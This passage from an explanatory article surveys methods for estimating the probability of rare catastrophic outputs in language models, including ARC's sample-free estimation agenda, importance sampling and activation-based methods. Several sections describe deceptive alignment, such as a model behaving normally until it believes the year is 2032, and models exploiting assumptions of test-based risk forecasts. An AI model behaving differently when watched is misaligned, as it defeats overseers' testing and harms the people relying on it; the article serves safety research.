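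A single gain per layer describes newer designs less accurately. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several parallel copies of the residual stream and mixes them using matrices with non-negative entries, whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such a matrix can't increase the norm of an error, although the layers' outputs still can. In Kimi K3, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), a layer can draw on summaries of earlier blocks of layers as well as the running total. An early error can therefore bypass most of the layers in between, or a later layer can give it little weight.

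Expert routing adds sudden jumps. Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. An error just large enough to change that choice replaces one expert's output with another's, and the Jacobian doesn't predict this jump.

A 5% error budget may also be too loose for estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a harmful output occurs when some Gaussian quantity is more than six standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion. Overestimating the standard deviation by 5% makes the estimated probability 5.6 times too high. That error could be acceptable for a warning system but not for a precise risk estimate.

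### What training changes

Training can create correlations that no small set of cumulants captures. Suppose ten neurons each output +1 or −1 at random, except that their product is always +1. Any nine of them are independent, so every cumulant up to the ninth order is the same as for ten independent neurons. Only their joint tenth-order cumulant reflects the constraint, and a layer of 7,168 neurons has about 10³² such cumulants, one for each set of ten neurons. An estimator can't track them all, so it has to select the ones that matter.

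A later layer can also recompute something an earlier layer already computed. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a two-layer example with a complicated yes-or-no function h. The first layer outputs x and h(x). The second computes h(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the two values match, which they always do. A layer-by-layer method that can't analyze h treats the two values as independent coin flips and estimates an average output of 0.5. The approximation at each layer is reasonable, but the errors are perfectly correlated.

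ARC considers this a fundamental flaw of layer-by-layer modelling and suggests modelling all the layers together. However, if the joint model allows combinations of activations that no input can produce, it will be wrong about any network that checks its own consistency. If it excludes them, its estimate can be above zero only if some real input causes the harmful output, and confirming that such an input exists may be infeasible. ARC tentatively suggests tracking summary statistics that don't have to correspond to any actual distribution.

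Attention is a further obstacle because the exact covariance formulas don't cover softmax. Softmax takes exponentials, so rare large values can strongly affect the mean. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the median of eˣ is 1 but its mean is 90. Softmax then divides each exponential by their sum, which limits the result but makes every attention weight depend on all the others.

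The distribution of real text has no convenient formula either. Cumulant propagation starts from Gaussian inputs, but developers have only examples of what users write. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, accepts sampling for this part of the problem because training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. For example, if the inputs are Gaussian with an unknown mean, developers can estimate the mean from T examples and use a sample-free method for the rest of the calculation. The squared error still falls only as 1/T, though it can be smaller than the error from running the T examples through the network.

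Generating text makes the chain of layers much longer, because a language model writes one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input. An analysis of a whole answer therefore has to pass through every layer once per token. For Kimi K3, a 1,000-token answer makes a chain of 93,000 layers, 13 times the model's width.

Choosing a token also makes small errors all-or-nothing, because an error affects the text only if it changes the token, and it can then change everything that follows. If an approximation independently preserved each token with probability 99.9%, it would preserve a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. Listing the possible answers doesn't avoid this problem, because there are too many. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens.

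### Why ARC wants estimates without sampling

Some failures matter even if testers never see them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, a failure that occurs in one in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but would cause harm later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally unless its input convinces it that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on news articles to make it seem like 2032, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit.

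Hilton instead proposes randomising the details that testers can't get right, such as the name of the president. A tiny share of the resulting inputs might then be convincing. Sampling would probably miss them, but an estimator could identify several conditions inside the model that jointly trigger the harmful behaviour and calculate how often they coincide. In ARC's illustration, the output is catastrophic only if 20 features are all active, and each is active with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small to measure by sampling.

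Searching for a bad input can also fail outright. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

The estimates wouldn't have to be precise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless model to take by chance, so a deceptive model should have a much higher probability of taking one. An error of a factor of 5.6 might then not matter. But ARC acknowledges that if a deceptive model can anticipate an opportunity that testers can't include in their distribution, an accurate estimate over that distribution will miss it. The approach also needs a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic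 output, and ARC doesn't yet know how to build one.

### Carrying advice through training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to start from its method for random networks and update the estimator as training changes the weights. Every network starts out random, so ARC compares its existing result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates extra information, which ARC calls advice, after each training step. The advice would specify which higher-order correlations to track. In the ten-neuron example, it would identify the ten neurons, and the estimator could leave out nearly all the other tenth-order cumulants.

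The advice could be a new distribution for the weights, under which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. Treating a trained network as an ordinary random one won't work, and ARC expects that doing so would give terrible estimates of catastrophic risk.

ARC plans to record each piece of a network's structure as training adds it, and hopes this will avoid the need to find structure that might be hidden in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If the same could happen to a network's weights, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case.

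Developers could then train the model to lower its estimated probability of producing a catastrophic output, even if no one had ever observed one. ARC has tried a simple version of this on random networks, training one network to imitate another by minimising an estimated loss. The method worked, but no better than ordinary training.

Turning structure into advice is still mostly an idea. The Alignment Research Center researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The compression idea also has a known difficulty. If a model begins by applying a hard-to-reverse function to its own weights, a short description of the weights may not help with the function's output.

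### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton ran the first tests on trained language models, which had one, two or four layers and a width of 512. They fed in random tokens from eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish text, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs per distribution and found values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would nearly always find no examples.

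They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare token more common. It then weights each success by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one, which keeps the estimate correct on average.
- **Activation extrapolation** fits a distribution to the model's activations or outputs and estimates how much of it produces the rare token. The better version splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,000 activations yield 4.3 billion combinations.

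Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination. A simpler method that fitted a Gaussian barely beat guessing the same probability for every token. According to Hilton, the team had found that a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the outputs described the tails poorly, which is a bad sign for Gaussian closures.

That ranking depends partly on the scoring. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which someone testing a real model wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that allows zeros. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination gave estimates that were usually too high.

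Parulekar and Liu's own method moves a population of final activations towards the rare outcome in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did best because its errors were overestimates. The new method's median tuning loss was 5.1 times as high with a Gaussian distribution of activations as with a heavy-tailed one.

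Both activation methods run the real model to its final layer and approximate only the activations there. No error passes from one approximate layer to the next, so neither method tests whether errors compound. The evidence that a full layer-by-layer estimate can beat sampling on rare events still comes from random networks.

Yang and colleagues extended importance sampling to generated text, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They slightly altered a copy of the model's weights so that it produced the rare event more often, then reweighted its outputs. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training the copy is counted. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged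 a factor of about 16 for events in this range.

This weakens the argument that the probabilities of very rare events must be estimated without sampling. But the researchers chose events whose probabilities they could check independently, and they had a smooth training signal for each one. A hidden trigger, such as the year being 2032, might not provide such a signal.

### What sampling and partial analyses can answer

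Sampling runs the exact model, so its error doesn't grow with depth or output length. Greater depth or length only increases the compute needed for each run.

The rarity of a behaviour limits sampling much more than the depth of the network does. If a million test runs show no failures, the failure rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that still allows up to 7,500 failures a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of rarer failures by measuring how easily different test queries trigger a behaviour and extrapolating to the much larger number of queries in deployment. This method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and a model that behaves differently under testing could exploit that assumption.

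Importance sampling reintroduces some compounding when the output is long. The weight of a text is the product of one probability ratio per token, and 100 ratios of 1.05 multiply to about 131. Yang and colleagues point out that small per-token differences like these can make the weights vary greatly. The estimate is still correct on average, but a single run may be far off.

Partial analyses get around depth by letting the real model do most of the work. An SAE that reads layer 40 receives exact activations, because the original model has computed the first 39 layers. It has a local error but no carried error, unless someone splices its output back in. Different methods suit different safety questions:

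| Method | Question it can help answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | How often does the model fail on inputs like the test inputs? | Does it fail on inputs that testers can't reproduce? |
| Importance sampling | How likely is a specified rare failure? | Are there failures that the search can't reach? |
| SAE at one layer | Is a known warning sign active on this input? | How does the model use that information later? |
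| SAEs at a few layers | How does a feature change between those layers? | What does the rest of the model contribute? |
| One prompt with error terms | Which features probably led to this output? | Would another prompt use the same mechanism? |
| Guaranteed bounds | Can any permitted input break a simple rule? | Does the rule hold in models much larger than today's certified ones? |

None of the partial analyses gives the probability of a catastrophe over a broad range of inputs. They can still catch a problem on a given input, which makes them useful for monitoring a deployed model or investigating an incident.

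SAEs can also miss rare failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that an SAE's training text is unlikely to include any catastrophic inputs, so the SAE may never learn the features that matter on them. A feature that signals an intention to harm could be almost useless for reconstructing ordinary activations. ARC has outlined an SAE that trains on a calculated distribution of activations instead of sampled activations, but it still needs a training objective that gives enough weight to rare, dangerous cases.

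An imperfect analysis of a model's internals can also guide sampling without biasing the result. Liu and colleagues pause a batch of partly written answers at regular intervals, group similar ones, and copy some while dropping others. They adjust each answer's weight to compensate, so poor grouping makes the estimate less efficient but leaves it correct on average.

In a test on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the choice of groups affected how many samples were needed to estimate the probability of a toxic story, which was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Grouping by how toxic the text already was took about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy. Grouping by the model's internal activations early in the story, then by toxicity, took fewer than half as many, but the spread between runs was still larger than the probability itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same combination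 gave estimates within 26% of the reference rate in each of three categories of harmful request, but those rates, between 0.25% and 3.8%, were high enough for plain sampling to measure.
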